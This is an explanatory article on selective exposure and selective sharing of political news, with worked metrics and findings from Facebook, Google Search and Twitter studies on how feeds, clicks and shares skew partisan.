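# Selective sharing and selective exposure: what people pass on from mixed news, and what AI systems learn from it

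## What selective exposure and selective sharing mean

Selective exposure is the tendency of people to see and open news that suits their politics more than news that does not. Selective sharing is the tendency to pass on mainly news that suits their politics, even when the news they see is mixed. A person can show either tendency or both.

A left-leaning reader in the United States might see 100 stories that favour the left and 100 that favour the right in her social media feed in one week, and read a fair number of each. If she forwards ten stories to friends, all from the left half, her friends get only one side from her even though she reads both. The software behind her feed may also learn her tastes from what she forwards. Forwards alone don't show whether she dislikes right-leaning stories or reads them with interest but doesn't share them. If the software treats the lack of forwards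 as dislike, it will show her fewer right-leaning stories, so her choices about what to share will limit what she can read. How far this happens in practice depends on how one-sided people's sharing is and what the software learns from it.

### The stages a story passes through

A story is *congenial* to a reader if it favours the reader's political side, and *uncongenial* if it favours the other side. *Exposure* means that the story appeared in front of the reader, whether or not she read it. Each appearance is an *impression*. To *share* a story is to pass it on to others, for instance by posting a link or forwarding it in a message. A *recommender* is software that chooses and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what the user will do with each.

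A story goes through six stages between the newsroom and the recommender's next round of learning, and different people or systems select what passes through at each stage.

| Stage | Who selects | What the selection settles |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Journalists, editors and publishers | Which events become stories, and with what slant |
| Shown | The user, by following accounts and outlets; friends, by posting; the recommender, by ranking | Which of the available stories reach the user's screen |
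| Opened | The user | Which headlines to click, and how long to stay |
| Shared | The user | Which of the stories seen to pass on, and to whom |
| Received by others | The recommender again, and the followers themselves | Which shared stories the followers see and open |
| Used as training data | The engineers who build the recommender | Which recorded actions it learns from, and how much each one counts |

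Selective exposure covers only a reader's own choices about what to follow and open. If a recommender hides stories that conflict with a reader's views, and the reader would have opened them, the reader has a one-sided feed without having chosen it.

Selective sharing concerns the stories a person has already seen, so measuring it requires counting impressions as well as shares. The *share rate* for one kind of story is the number of shares divided by the number of impressions. The *share-rate ratio*, written k, is the share rate of congenial stories divided by that of uncongenial ones. Suppose a man sees 100 congenial and 100 uncongenial stories, and shares eight congenial and two uncongenial. His share rates are 8% and 2%, so k is 4. His sister sees 160 congenial and 40 uncongenial stories and also shares eight and two. Both of her share rates are 5%, so k is 1, which means she isn't sharing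 selectively. Her shares are 80% congenial because the stories she sees are 80% congenial. The two of them share the same mix, so the difference between them can't be detected from their posts alone.

### How a recommender chooses

When a user opens a feed, the recommender gathers candidate stories and estimates how likely the user is to click on, read, share or otherwise act on each one. It combines these estimates into a score, using a formula that varies by platform, and shows the highest-scoring stories in order. It then records what the user did and uses those records as examples for its next predictions. The estimates can draw on two kinds of evidence, described in Raza and Ding's (2020) survey, *News Recommender System*. Content-based filtering compares a story's text and topic with a profile of what the user has read before. Collaborative filtering uses behaviour instead of content,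 recommending stories that people with similar histories chose. Many systems combine the two.

News is harder to recommend than films or music. A story may lose its value in hours, often before enough people have reacted to it for collaborative filtering to work. Many readers are anonymous and have never stated their interests, so the software has to infer them from clicks, browsing patterns and reading time. Raza and Ding point out that these signals can mislead, since a long reading time may only mean that the reader was tired or had left the page open. Shares can also mislead, although they look like a better signal because sharing is more deliberate than clicking. People share with an audience in mind, so if a reader forwards only left-leaning stories, her shares may reveal more about her friends than about what she reads.

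### From election studies to the laboratory

Psychologists trace the suspicion that people favour information that agrees with them back to William James and even Francis Bacon. Its modern history starts with the *Erie County Study, 1940* (archived in 2006), in which Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet interviewed voters in an Ohio county during that year's presidential campaign and tracked changes in how they meant to vote. Most newspapers backed the Republican candidate. Among people with similar schooling, Republicans read the papers more and Democrats listened to the radio more, according to a chapter by the three researchers reprinted in Schramm's *Mass Communications* (1960). Each side found its own medium closer to its ideas, and the better educated also thought it more truthful. The researchers concluded that people tend to look for political views like their own. They also found that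 the voters who read and heard most about the campaign were the least likely to change their minds.

This evidence was suggestive but not conclusive. Radio content also favoured the Republicans, though less than newspapers did, and Democrats may have preferred radio partly because Roosevelt spoke so well on it. Maxwell McCombs, in his foreword to Lowery and De Fleur (1983), *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, cautioned that a number of the Erie County findings belong to a time before television, when the vast majority of voters identified strongly with a party.

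Leon Festinger proposed a mechanism for selective exposure in 1957. According to his theory of cognitive dissonance, people who have committed to an attitude or a decision feel discomfort when they face information that conflicts with it, so they gather supporting information and neglect the rest. Psychologists could test this prediction in a laboratory. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual procedure. Participants first state an attitude or make a decision, for instance about the guilt of a defendant in a mock trial. They then get a list of article titles or abstracts, typically half for their position and half against it, and the researcher counts which ones they pick. In an early example from 1961, mothers said whether they thought heredity or environment mattered more in child development, then chose between two speeches,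 overwhelmingly picking the one that supported their view.

But when Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed 14 research reports in 1965, they found that laboratory studies contradicted the prediction about as often as they confirmed it. Outside the laboratory, people did hear mostly their own side, but Freedman and Sears offered another explanation, that most people's surroundings contain mostly congenial information. They called this *de facto* selective exposure. Education, occupation and social ties shape both what people believe and what information reaches them. In a second review, *Selective Exposure to Information* (1967), Sears and Freedman set out to clarify the term and asked whether a psychological preference for supportive information explained the pattern. The distinction between exposure and preference matters as much for a modern feed, since someone shown mostly congenial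 stories will open and share mostly congenial stories whether or not she prefers them.

The idea lost favour after these reviews but recovered in the mid-1980s, when Dieter Frey and John Cotton separately examined a larger set of experiments and concluded that the preference was real under some conditions, such as strong commitment to a view. The supply of news was also changing by then, and Natalie Stroud later studied Americans who could choose among cable channels, talk radio and political websites. In her survey data from around the 2004 election, conservative Republicans were more likely than liberal Democrats to watch Fox News, listen to conservative talk radio, and read a newspaper that had endorsed George W. Bush. Her later paper, *Polarization and Partisan Selective Exposure* (2010), used the National Annenberg Election Survey to follow attitudes over time and found that using like-minded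 outlets leads to polarization.

Surveys of this kind depend on what people remember and are willing to say about their habits. *Media Measurement Matters*, by Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, notes that American survey answers suggest high selective exposure, while web-browsing records show much more overlap between the two sides. A person may name Fox News as a favourite partly to show which side she is on.

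### How strong the preference is

In 2009, Hart and colleagues pooled experiments from 91 studies, with just under 8,000 participants in 300 separate groups. They measured the preference as d, the difference between people's liking for congenial and uncongenial information in standard deviations. The average d was 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39), which is usually called a moderate effect. They converted d to odds with the formula ln(odds) = 1.81 × d, which gives odds of 1.92, so people were almost twice as likely to select congenial information as uncongenial. With equal numbers of articles on each side, about 66 in every 100 choices would be congenial. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

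For political topics the average was higher, at 0.46, or roughly 70 choices in 100 by the same arithmetic. The preference varied a great deal, and much of the variation fits two competing motives. One is the wish to defend what one already thinks. The preference was about twice as large on issues tied to lasting values, such as abortion, as on other issues (0.51 against 0.24). It was 0.69 in closed-minded groups and 0.11 in open-minded ones, though that comparison included only six groups of each kind. Confident people showed a weaker preference than unconfident people, as one would expect if it serves to protect existing views.

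The other motive is the wish to be right, or at least well prepared. Participants who expected to debate an issue had good reason to study their opponents' arguments, and in the 11 groups where uncongenial information was more useful, the preference reversed to −0.39. The defensive factors together explained 13% of the variation between groups and the accuracy factors another 7%, leaving most of it unexplained.

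These figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a news feed. University students made up 84% of the groups, the median study dates from 1981, and the most common set-up offered two articles on each side. The preference was larger (0.66) in the few groups that were not made up entirely of students. The experiments do show that a preference exists when the supply is balanced, which Freedman and Sears had doubted. Hart and colleagues ensured this balance by leaving out any study that did not offer participants both sides. They give the example of Nixon's supporters, who paid less attention than other voters to news against him, which would not show a preference if they also paid less attention to news in general. Claims about sharing also need to compare how people treat news from each side.

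### Seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement

People may prefer congenial news because they are drawn to agreement, averse to disagreement, or both. The difference hardly shows in an experiment with two articles, because picking one often means leaving the other. It matters a lot in a feed, where someone averse to disagreement will scroll past opposing stories that someone merely drawn to agreement would still read.

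In *Echo chambers online?*, Garrett (2009) studied 727 readers of two partisan American websites, the left-wing AlterNet and the right-wing WorldNetDaily, in February and March 2005. Each reader chose a political issue and saw the headline, source and a two-line excerpt for five current news items about it. The readers ticked the items they wanted to read, then rated separately how much they expected each item to support and to challenge their own opinion, on scales from 2 to 10. They then had 15 minutes to read the items they had ticked, while the software timed them.

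Expected support clearly raised the odds that a reader would tick an item, by about 28% for each extra point on the scale (coefficient 0.25). Expected challenge lowered the odds by about 6% per point (coefficient −0.06), but that result was only marginally significant. Once readers had opened a story, the aversion disappeared. They spent roughly 9% longer on a story for each point of challenge, compared with 2% for each point of support. Garrett allows that readers may have spent some of this time looking for flaws.

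People rated the items just after choosing them and may have adjusted the ratings to fit their choices, which is a weakness in the design. But the weak aversion is more striking given the sample, because these readers should have been especially likely to shun the other side. Three-fifths of them called themselves strong partisans, about three times the national proportion, and all of them already read a partisan site.

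The warning Garrett drew from the result applies directly to recommenders. People who like agreement and tolerate disagreement will keep seeing both as long as both are available. But if a news service guesses its users' politics and leaves out opposing views, few users may object, because their interest in agreement is stronger than their interest in other perspectives.

### Sharing as a separate step

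For most of this history, researchers studied only which news people chose to read. People passed news on mostly by word of mouth, which left no record. In *Partisan Sharing*, An, Quercia and Crowcroft (2014) wrote that no earlier work had looked at what people do after exposure, and they called the tendency to share like-minded articles and avoid conflicting ones "partisan sharing". Computer scientists had already analysed large numbers of posts on Twitter and Facebook, but seldom to test ideas from political science.

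Social media made sharing measurable because each post is a dated record of who shared which link. Researchers could collect these records for thousands of people over months without relying on anyone's memory. The Facebook posts in *Partisan Sharing*, for example, date from April to September 2010. No earlier method measured sharing well. Survey answers were unreliable, laboratory choices came from small groups, and a study in which participants carried phones that recorded nearby broadcasts could show only what was playing in the room.

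Sharing also involves a motive that the laboratory work had largely left aside, the wish to make an impression on others. Hart and colleagues had wanted to include this motive in their analysis but found too little evidence to do so. In the standard experiment, a participant picks an article to read. Someone who posts an article is also showing it to friends, family and perhaps an employer, and may have reasons to post it or hold it back that are unrelated to wanting to read it.

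The steps can still influence one another. In *Incidental Exposure, Selective Exposure, and Political Information Sharing*, Weeks, Lane and colleagues (2017) surveyed the same Americans twice and found that strong partisans who came across opposing information by accident then looked for more like-minded content, which encouraged them to share political information on social media. For strong partisans, a more mixed feed could therefore lead to more sharing.

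## How much opposing news people see and open

Researchers need records of what appeared on people's screens to measure how mixed a feed is, and few people outside the platforms have had access to them. The largest measurements come from Facebook in the United States between 2014 and 2020, and Facebook staff carried out or took part in much of the work. A smaller university study of Google Search covers 2018 and 2020.

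### Friends, ranking and clicks

In 2015 three Facebook researchers, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, published *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, which traced news links from July 2014 to January 2015. They studied 10.1 million active American users who had stated a political leaning in their profiles. Software separated "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, from sport and entertainment, and the researchers kept the 226,000 hard stories that at least 20 of these users had shared. They scored each story by the average leaning of the people who shared it, so a story shared mostly by conservatives counted as conservative regardless of its content.

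Over the six months, the users' friends gave them about 3.8 billion chances to see a hard news story. Stories appeared on screen about 903 million times, and the users clicked 59 million times. The table shows how much of the news was uncongenial at each stage. Its figures come from *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015), a summary written for the company's research site. The journal article puts the friends' figures one percentage point higher.

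| Hard news on Facebook, 2014–2015 | Uncongenial share, liberals | Uncongenial share, conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If it came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 23% | 34% |
| Appeared in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

Friends made the biggest difference for liberals, cutting the share of opposing news to about half of what random users would have supplied. This looks like the *de facto* selective exposure that Freedman and Sears described. Still, 20% of the median liberal's friends who stated a leaning were conservatives, and 18% of the median conservative's were liberals.

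Ranking removed much less opposing news. Liberals were 8% less likely to see an uncongenial story shared by a friend than a congenial one, and conservatives were 5% less likely. These figures also depend on how far people scrolled, since a story near the bottom of a feed may never appear on screen. At the last step, after an adjustment for people's habit of clicking on items near the top, liberals were 6% less likely to click on an uncongenial story than on a congenial one, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

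Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited opposing news more than Facebook's ranking did. This was true for conservatives in their data, but for liberals, ranking removed slightly more opposing news than their choices about what to click. Facebook also suggests friends, so users' friend networks aren't purely their own choice either. Messing acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the original conclusion had ignored this.

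People favor congenial stories far less when clicking on Facebook than in laboratory experiments, where Hart and colleagues found them almost twice as likely to choose congenial information. On Facebook, conservatives were about 1.2 times as likely to click on a congenial story as on an uncongenial one, and liberals about 1.06 times. One reason may be that a feed, unlike most of the experiments, doesn't make people choose one story over another. Among users whose friends had shared at least one story from each side, 54% clicked on an uncongenial story at some point in the six months, and 87% clicked on a congenial one.

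These findings cover only people who state their politics. According to *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), a follow-up note by the same researchers, such people made up a quarter of active American adults on Facebook, used the site more than others did, and were more often men. Within the sample, people with a weaker stated leaning had more opposing news at every stage, so the feeds of less political users may have been more mixed than the table suggests.

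### Segregation among 208 million users

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, studied 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They compared the political news that users could have seen in their feeds with what they saw and what they engaged with. Ideological segregation, the separation between liberal and conservative audiences, was high and rose at each step. A substantial part of the news on Facebook had an exclusively conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent. This part contained most of the stories that Meta's fact-checking partners had identified as misinformation.

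The index behind these results comes from 2011 work by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. It is 0 when liberals and conservatives read the same things in the same proportions, and 1 when their reading doesn't overlap at all. It equals the average conservative share of the audience for the items conservatives read, minus the same average for the items liberals read.

The answer depends on whether an item is a whole newspaper or a single column. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives each read one column in the same newspaper. Half of the newspaper's audience is conservative, so counting by newspaper gives an index of 50% minus 50%, or 0. Now suppose that 90 of the liberals and 10 of the conservatives read a left-wing column, and the other 10 liberals and 90 conservatives read a right-wing column. Counted by column, the audience is 10% conservative for the left-wing column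 and 90% conservative for the right-wing one. On average, conservatives read a column whose audience is 82% conservative, and liberals read one whose audience is 18% conservative, so the index is 82% minus 18%, or 0.64.

González-Bailón and colleagues calculated the index by website and by individual story, and found much more segregation by story. Curation bubbles, groups of users who share and see politically consistent stories from many outlets, would produce this difference.

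The two versions also give different results for ranking, as Messing pointed out in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). Segregation was higher in what users saw than in what they could have seen when measured by website, but there was no meaningful difference when it was measured by story. Messing argued that the story-level result is more trustworthy, because a website average makes YouTube or Reddit look moderate when both carry plenty of material from each extreme. If links to such mixed sites rank poorly, segregation by website will rise after ranking even though the individual stories are no more one-sided than before. The paper's claim about engagement has the same weakness, since the difference between available and engaged-with news appears only in the website-level data, according to a caption in the paper that Messing quotes.

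In the same issue, González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall story-level figure hides real effects. Ranking increased segregation in links posted by friends and by Pages, the public profiles of outlets and organisations, but greatly reduced it in links posted in groups. Ranking also increased segregation among the users most interested in politics. They added that audience scores clustered more at the two extremes after ranking, whether they counted by website or by story.

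The two sides also disagreed about an experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues, which gave some of its roughly 23,000 users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Messing noted that people with the ranked feed saw less political content from like-minded sources. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that ranking increased exposure to like-minded sources across posts in general, and that the experiment was not designed to measure segregation across the platform.

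Messing co-wrote the 2015 paper and worked at Facebook until January 2020, so he has a stake in the question, but the objection holds for the overall claim. The story-level data don't show that ranking drove the two audiences further apart on average in 2020. The audiences were already far apart in what their friends, Pages and groups had posted, and ranking moved different parts of the feed in different directions.

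### How much of the feed comes from one's own side

Segregation compares two audiences and doesn't describe any one person's feed. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports what individual American adults saw on Facebook between late June and late September 2020. A "source" in the study is the friend, Page or group that posted an item. Facebook's software estimated each user's leaning on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and a Page or group's score was the average of its audience's scores. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative, and those in between as neither.

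The median user got 50.4% of all content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. For news alone, the like-minded share was 47%. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, while 23% got less than a quarter from them. Content is classified by its source, so a cousin's holiday photographs count as like-minded if the cousin votes the same way as the user. Most of this content had little to do with public affairs, since news made up only 6.7% of the median user's feed.

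The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 consenting users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For half of them, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed. Like-minded content made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Content from opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and content from sources that were neither like-minded nor opposing rose more, from 25.6% to 35.9%. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility towards the other party.

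The users' engagement with the posts is more relevant to sharing. They engaged less with like-minded sources in total because they saw fewer of their posts, but they engaged with a larger proportion of the ones they saw. Their rate of commenting and resharing per impression rose by 0.13 standard deviations for like-minded sources and fell by 0.02 for opposing sources. A rise in k, the share-rate ratio, would widen the gap in this way, but the measure combines comments with reshares, so it can't isolate sharing. The demotion may also have removed mainly the weaker like-minded posts, in which case the remaining ones would attract more engagement without any change in people's tastes.

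### What Google Search showed and what people clicked

On a search engine, unlike a feed, the user starts by asking for something. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, recruited Americans to install a browser extension that saved the search results pages they saw. It saved results for 276 people in late 2018 and 459 between April and December 2020. Separate records covered the results they clicked and the news sites they visited, whether or not they got there through search.

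The researchers scored each news site from −1 to 1 according to whether Democrats or Republicans on Twitter shared it more. They then compared the average strong Republican with the average strong Democrat. The gap between them was 0.062 in 2018 and 0.037 in 2020 for the results Google showed, 0.106 and 0.096 for the results people clicked, and 0.206 and 0.134 for all their news browsing. The 2020 gap in the results shown was only slightly larger than the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, and the 2020 gap in browsing matched the distance between Fox News and Breitbart.

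Google showed the two sides similar results, but they differed more in what they chose. The differences in what Google showed were inconsistent, and search terms and demographics largely explained them. Clicking was uneven between the two sides, as it had been on Facebook in 2014–2015. Strong Republicans chose more right-leaning sites than independents did, even after accounting for search terms, but strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents.

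The samples are small, and people who let researchers record their browsing may not be typical. The scores also apply to whole websites, so they don't capture differences between the articles people chose on the same site.

### Counting outlets or articles

In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (July 2026), Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues scored the slant of about a million articles that the 100 or so largest American news sites had published in 2019. To do this, they trained a language model on 3,033 articles that human raters had placed on a scale from very left-wing to very right-wing. On articles held back from training, the model's scores correlated at 0.71 with the raters' scores. Unlike the Facebook and Google studies, this one judged each article by its text and not by who shared or read it.

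Only 30% of the variation in slant was between outlets, and the rest was between articles from the same outlet. The researchers combined the scores with Facebook's counts of who saw and clicked on each article in 2019. The articles that Republicans clicked on were, on average, 0.78 points to the right of those that Democrats clicked on, on a five-point scale. That is 89% of the distance between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article. When the researchers instead gave every article its outlet's average score, as many earlier studies had done, the measured gap was about a third smaller.

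The gap between the articles that appeared in people's feeds was already 83% as large as the gap between the articles they opened. This fits the Facebook figures from 2014–2015, in which friends mattered more than clicks for liberals. It does not isolate the effect of ranking, because what appears in a feed also depends on whom and what people follow. The dataset includes only articles that users had shared publicly at least 100 times, which makes the gap look slightly larger than it was. The researchers also estimated party registration from the political pages people liked, though a separate panel of registered voters gave a result within 3%.

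In that panel, from the last three months of 2019, the gap between what Republicans and Democrats read also depended on how they reached an article. They read articles 0.52 points apart in visits that began on social media, 0.50 in visits that began on an outlet's homepage, and 0.10 in visits from search engines. When the researchers compared people reading the same outlet, the gap fell to 0.01 for homepage visits and 0.12 for social media visits. Republicans and Democrats who started from homepages chose different outlets but read similar articles within each one. Those who came from social media also saw and chose different articles within the same outlet, though the 0.12 estimate is only marginally significant.

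A recommender could therefore pass a test of diversity while showing a user only one side. For example, a conservative's feed could draw equally on five left-leaning and five right-leaning outlets but carry only the articles from each that conservatives like. The feed would be balanced by outlet even though its articles were one-sided. Measuring articles by their audiences can create the opposite error. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet print the same wire report, a measure based on who reads each copy would rate them as different even though the text is identical.

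The choice of unit also explains why the Facebook figures seem inconsistent. In 2014–2015, between a fifth and a third of the hard news that committed liberals and conservatives saw was opposing news. In 2020, the median user got under 15% of content from opposing sources. The first figure classifies news stories by who shared them, while the second classifies posts of every kind by who posted them and counts a wide range of sources as neither side, so the difference is not evidence of a decline. By both measures, feeds leaned clearly towards the user's own side but still regularly included the other. Neither figure measures how one-sided the articles themselves were.

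### Feeds since 2020

The figures for friends and ranking are the most likely to be out of date. They describe feeds that were mainly posts from friends and from Pages and groups people had chosen to follow or join. González-Bailón and Lazer noted in 2023 that Facebook had since begun adding posts chosen purely by its software. A recommender that can draw on the whole platform can change the mix far more than one that reorders friends' posts, so the 5% and 8% losses from 2014–2015 are a poor guide to its effect. Facebook's figures had already changed by 2020. Messing observed that liberals were seeing much more uncongenial content than in the 2015 paper and conservatives less, and that ranking now moved both groups towards liberal content.

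Facebook's figures also don't transfer easily to other sites. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) cites earlier research in which segregation was stronger on Facebook than on Reddit, where even users with extreme views had more mixed interactions. According to survey figures in Braghieri and colleagues, Facebook was still the most common social media source of news for American adults in 2025. The survey found that 32% regularly got news there, though 23% did so on X and 12% on TikTok.

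People's mild preference for clicking on stories that fit their views seems more likely to last, since it appeared on Facebook in 2014–2015 and again on Google in 2018 and 2020. But it depends on having a list of headlines to choose from. A video feed that automatically plays the next clip offers less choice, and a chatbot that replies with a single summary may offer none.

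## How one-sided sharing is, and how much of that is exposure

Researchers can often see people's posts but usually have no record of what those people saw before posting. They can calculate the *sharing skew* from posts alone. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of congenial to uncongenial shares, so it is 0 for a person who shares equally from both sides and rises by about 0.7 each time the ratio doubles. A high skew can come from a one-sided feed, selective sharing, or both.

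### Separating exposure from choice

The number of congenial stories a person shares equals the number she saw multiplied by her share rate for them. The same goes for uncongenial stories. Dividing one by the other gives

congenial shares / uncongenial shares = (congenial impressions / uncongenial impressions) × k

where k is the share-rate ratio. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(congenial shares / uncongenial shares) = ln(congenial impressions / uncongenial impressions) + ln k

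The impressions term on the right measures how one-sided the person's exposure was, and ln k measures selective sharing. The equation always holds because it follows from the definitions. A record of posts supplies only the left-hand side, so a researcher also needs the impressions term to work out k. Impressions include stories seen anywhere, such as on a newspaper's own website, and k covers every choice between seeing a story and posting it, including whether to open it.

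The liberals whom An and colleagues studied on Facebook in 2010 had an average skew of 1.82, equivalent to sharing 6.2 articles from liberal outlets for each one from a conservative outlet. If they saw two congenial stories for every uncongenial one, then ln k is 1.82 − 0.69 = 1.13 and k is 3.1, so they were about three times as likely to share a congenial story they saw as an uncongenial one. If they saw 6.2 congenial stories for every uncongenial one, then k is 1 and they did not share selectively.

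### Facebook posts in 2010

An and colleagues had no data on what their users saw. They collected links to 37 American news sites that 12,495 users of a Facebook personality-test app posted over six months. Software picked out the political articles, and the researchers labelled each one liberal, conservative or centrist by its outlet. Two-thirds of the users had posted only one news article, so the comparison between the two sides covers only the 149 declared liberals and 84 declared conservatives who had posted at least four political articles. The conservatives' average skew was 1.26, or 3.5 to 1.

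An and colleagues concluded that the liberals were more partisan. The table shows how far this conclusion depends on exposure by giving k for both groups under four assumptions about what they had seen.

| Assumed mix of stories seen | k, liberals | k, conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| As one-sided as their own posts | 1 | 1 |
| Two congenial stories for each uncongenial one | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| The same as in Facebook feeds in 2014–2015 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
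| The same for everyone, with 2.8 liberal stories for each conservative one | 2.2 | 9.8 |

The third assumption is that the 2010 sample saw the same mix of news as the users Bakshy and colleagues studied, among whom liberals saw about 3.5 congenial hard news stories for each uncongenial one and conservatives saw about two. The difference between the parties then disappears. The last assumption is that everyone chose from a common pool, with the same mix of political articles that the 2010 sample posted from the main partisan outlets. Conservatives then look far more selective than liberals, because they had to pass over more liberal stories to reach the conservative ones. None of these results is an estimate of k in 2010, because the 2014–2015 feeds came from different users, and An and colleagues counted only links that people posted themselves, many of which they may have found outside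 Facebook.

The score is the same whether someone posts one article from a side or none. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so An and colleagues counted it as 0, which is also the logarithm of 1. Someone who posts three liberal articles and no conservative ones gets the same score, 1.10, as someone who posts three liberal articles and one conservative one. The highest possible score also grows with the number of posts, because someone who posts n articles, all from one side, scores ln n.

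An and colleagues found that heavier sharers were more partisan, and inferred that people tune out the other side as they share more. The average score, ignoring its direction, was 1.2 for people who had posted four articles and 2 for those who had posted 20. But the highest possible score also rises, from 1.39 for four articles to 3.0 for 20, and the heavier sharers were further below their maximum. The scoring formula could produce almost exactly the reported pattern without any change in behaviour. If people at both levels of activity draw each post from their own side with a probability of 88%, the expected score is 1.2 for four articles and 2.1 for 20.

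The results for non-political news are better evidence that choice played some part. When conservatives posted about entertainment and other soft topics, they mostly posted from liberal outlets, as liberals did, including large general publishers such as *The New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. Conservatives had evidently come across these outlets, so a complete lack of contact can't explain why they posted so little of the outlets' political news. They may still have seen few of the political articles.

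The skew also fell slightly when states held primary elections. In states that voted in May, it was about 1.4 that month and 1.6 in other months. An and colleagues had expected a rise. They suggested that people's news became more balanced around elections, or that partisans were posting articles from the other side to mock them.

A small British study had similar results to the main one. An and colleagues recruited viewers of the BBC debate programme *Question Time* through Twitter in late 2012, and analysed 1,008 political articles that 71 of them had posted. Viewers on the left again had the higher skew, about 1.5. Among the 35 who answered a survey, those with a higher skew knew more about politics and were more likely to have decided whether to vote. Respondents also rated outlets on the other side as more biased. An and colleagues describe this distorted view of media bias as a consequence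 of partisan sharing, but they acknowledge that they couldn't test causes, and one survey with so few answers can't show which came first.

Labelling whole outlets can also hide selective sharing. *Analyzing User Ideologies and Shared News During the 2019 Argentinian Elections* (2023) scored individual articles by how far they favoured each of the two main coalitions. Supporters of the left and right both shared articles from *La Nación*, a right-leaning newspaper, but the articles the left shared were close to neutral on average, while those the right shared favoured its own coalition. If the articles were labelled by outlet, the left-wing users would seem to be sharing news that went against their views.

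### Fact-checks in the 2012 election

It is easier to separate choice from exposure when people see the same stories. In October 2012 three fact-checking organisations, PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, tweeted 194 verdicts on claims about Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. Followers of any of these accounts would have received some verdicts that helped Obama and some that helped Romney. In *Partisan Selective Sharing* (2017), Jieun Shin and Kjerstin Thorson report that partisans passed on the verdicts that praised their own candidate or damaged the other, so their own followers received a narrow selection.

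The detailed figures are in Shin (2016), in *Democrats vs. Republicans*, a dissertation on the same election. Of the 194 verdicts, 82 favoured Obama, 46 favoured Romney and 66 were neutral. Software inferred each user's party from a year of tweets and agreed with human coders 92% of the time. The verdicts that favoured Obama attracted 32,701 Democratic retweeters, people who passed the tweet on to their own followers, and only 591 Republican ones. The verdicts that favoured Romney attracted 3,602 Republicans and about 2,500 Democrats. (One table in the dissertation gives 1,583 Democrats, but the statistical tests use 2,501.)

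Republicans had about six congenial retweeters for each uncongenial one, and Democrats had 13. But more of the verdicts favoured Obama. If everyone had seen all of them, Democrats would have seen 1.8 congenial verdicts for each uncongenial one, and Republicans 0.56. Dividing each party's retweeter ratio by its verdict ratio gives a k of roughly 7 for Democrats and 11 for Republicans, so on this assumption Republicans were more selective, although the raw counts suggest the opposite.

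Both numbers are probably too high. Many people must have seen a verdict only because a friend retweeted it, and friends tend to pass on congenial ones, so exposure was more one-sided than assumed here. The counts are also of people, not retweets. Still, exposure would have had to be very lopsided to explain the whole pattern. Some people clearly saw verdicts they disliked, since 232 Republicans replied to pro-Obama verdicts with accusations of bias, and 98 Democrats did the same to pro-Romney ones.

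Shin also compared favourable verdicts with unfavourable ones. A verdict against Obama raised the Republican share of its retweeters by 29 percentage points compared with one that was neutral about him, while a verdict in Romney's favour raised it by 13. A verdict in Obama's favour raised the Democratic share by 14 points, and one against Romney raised it by 3, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that Republicans were keener to pass on bad news about their opponent. But the figures don't measure how often each party's supporters shared verdicts, and a change in one party's share of retweeters can also reflect what the other party did.

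### Comparing feeds with posts

The accounts a Twitter user follows can roughly substitute for data on which tweets the user was shown. A researcher can collect those accounts' tweets and compare them with the user's own. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2018), in *Political Discourse on Social Media*, did this for politically active users, mostly in the United States. Four of their datasets each cover between about 4,000 and 9,000 people who had tweeted repeatedly about gun control, abortion or Obama's health law in 2015 or 2016. A fifth covers 676,996 people who had retweeted presidential or vice-presidential candidates at least five times, with tweets from 2009 to 2016.

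Each tweet t with a link to a known news site gets a leaning ℓ(t) between 0 and 1, the conservative fraction of that site's audience on Facebook. *Production polarity* is the average leaning of the set P(u) of such tweets that user u posts:

p(u) = Σ ℓ(t) / |P(u)|

*Consumption polarity*, c(u), is the same average over the tweets posted by everyone the user follows. A user counts as partisan if p is within a chosen distance δ of either end of the scale. A *gatekeeper* is partisan in what she posts but not in what she receives:

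min{p, 1 − p} ≤ δ and min{c, 1 − c} > δ

Suppose a woman's feed has 50 links to a site with a leaning of 0.2 and 50 to a site with a leaning of 0.8. Her consumption polarity is 0.5. If she posts ten links, all to the left-leaning site, her production polarity is 0.2, so she is a gatekeeper at δ = 0.3.

Production and consumption polarity were closely correlated in all five political datasets, but hardly at all among people who tweeted about subjects such as food or *Game of Thrones*. Garimella and colleagues call this evidence of echo chambers, but it isn't evidence of selective sharing, because people who passed on a random sample of their feeds would produce the same correlation. Gatekeepers are the users who fit the idea of selective sharing from a mixed supply. Garimella and colleagues describe them as a small group but give no count, and a count would depend on δ. A user who receives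 links averaging 0.31 and posts links averaging 0.29 is a gatekeeper at δ = 0.3, though she barely selects.

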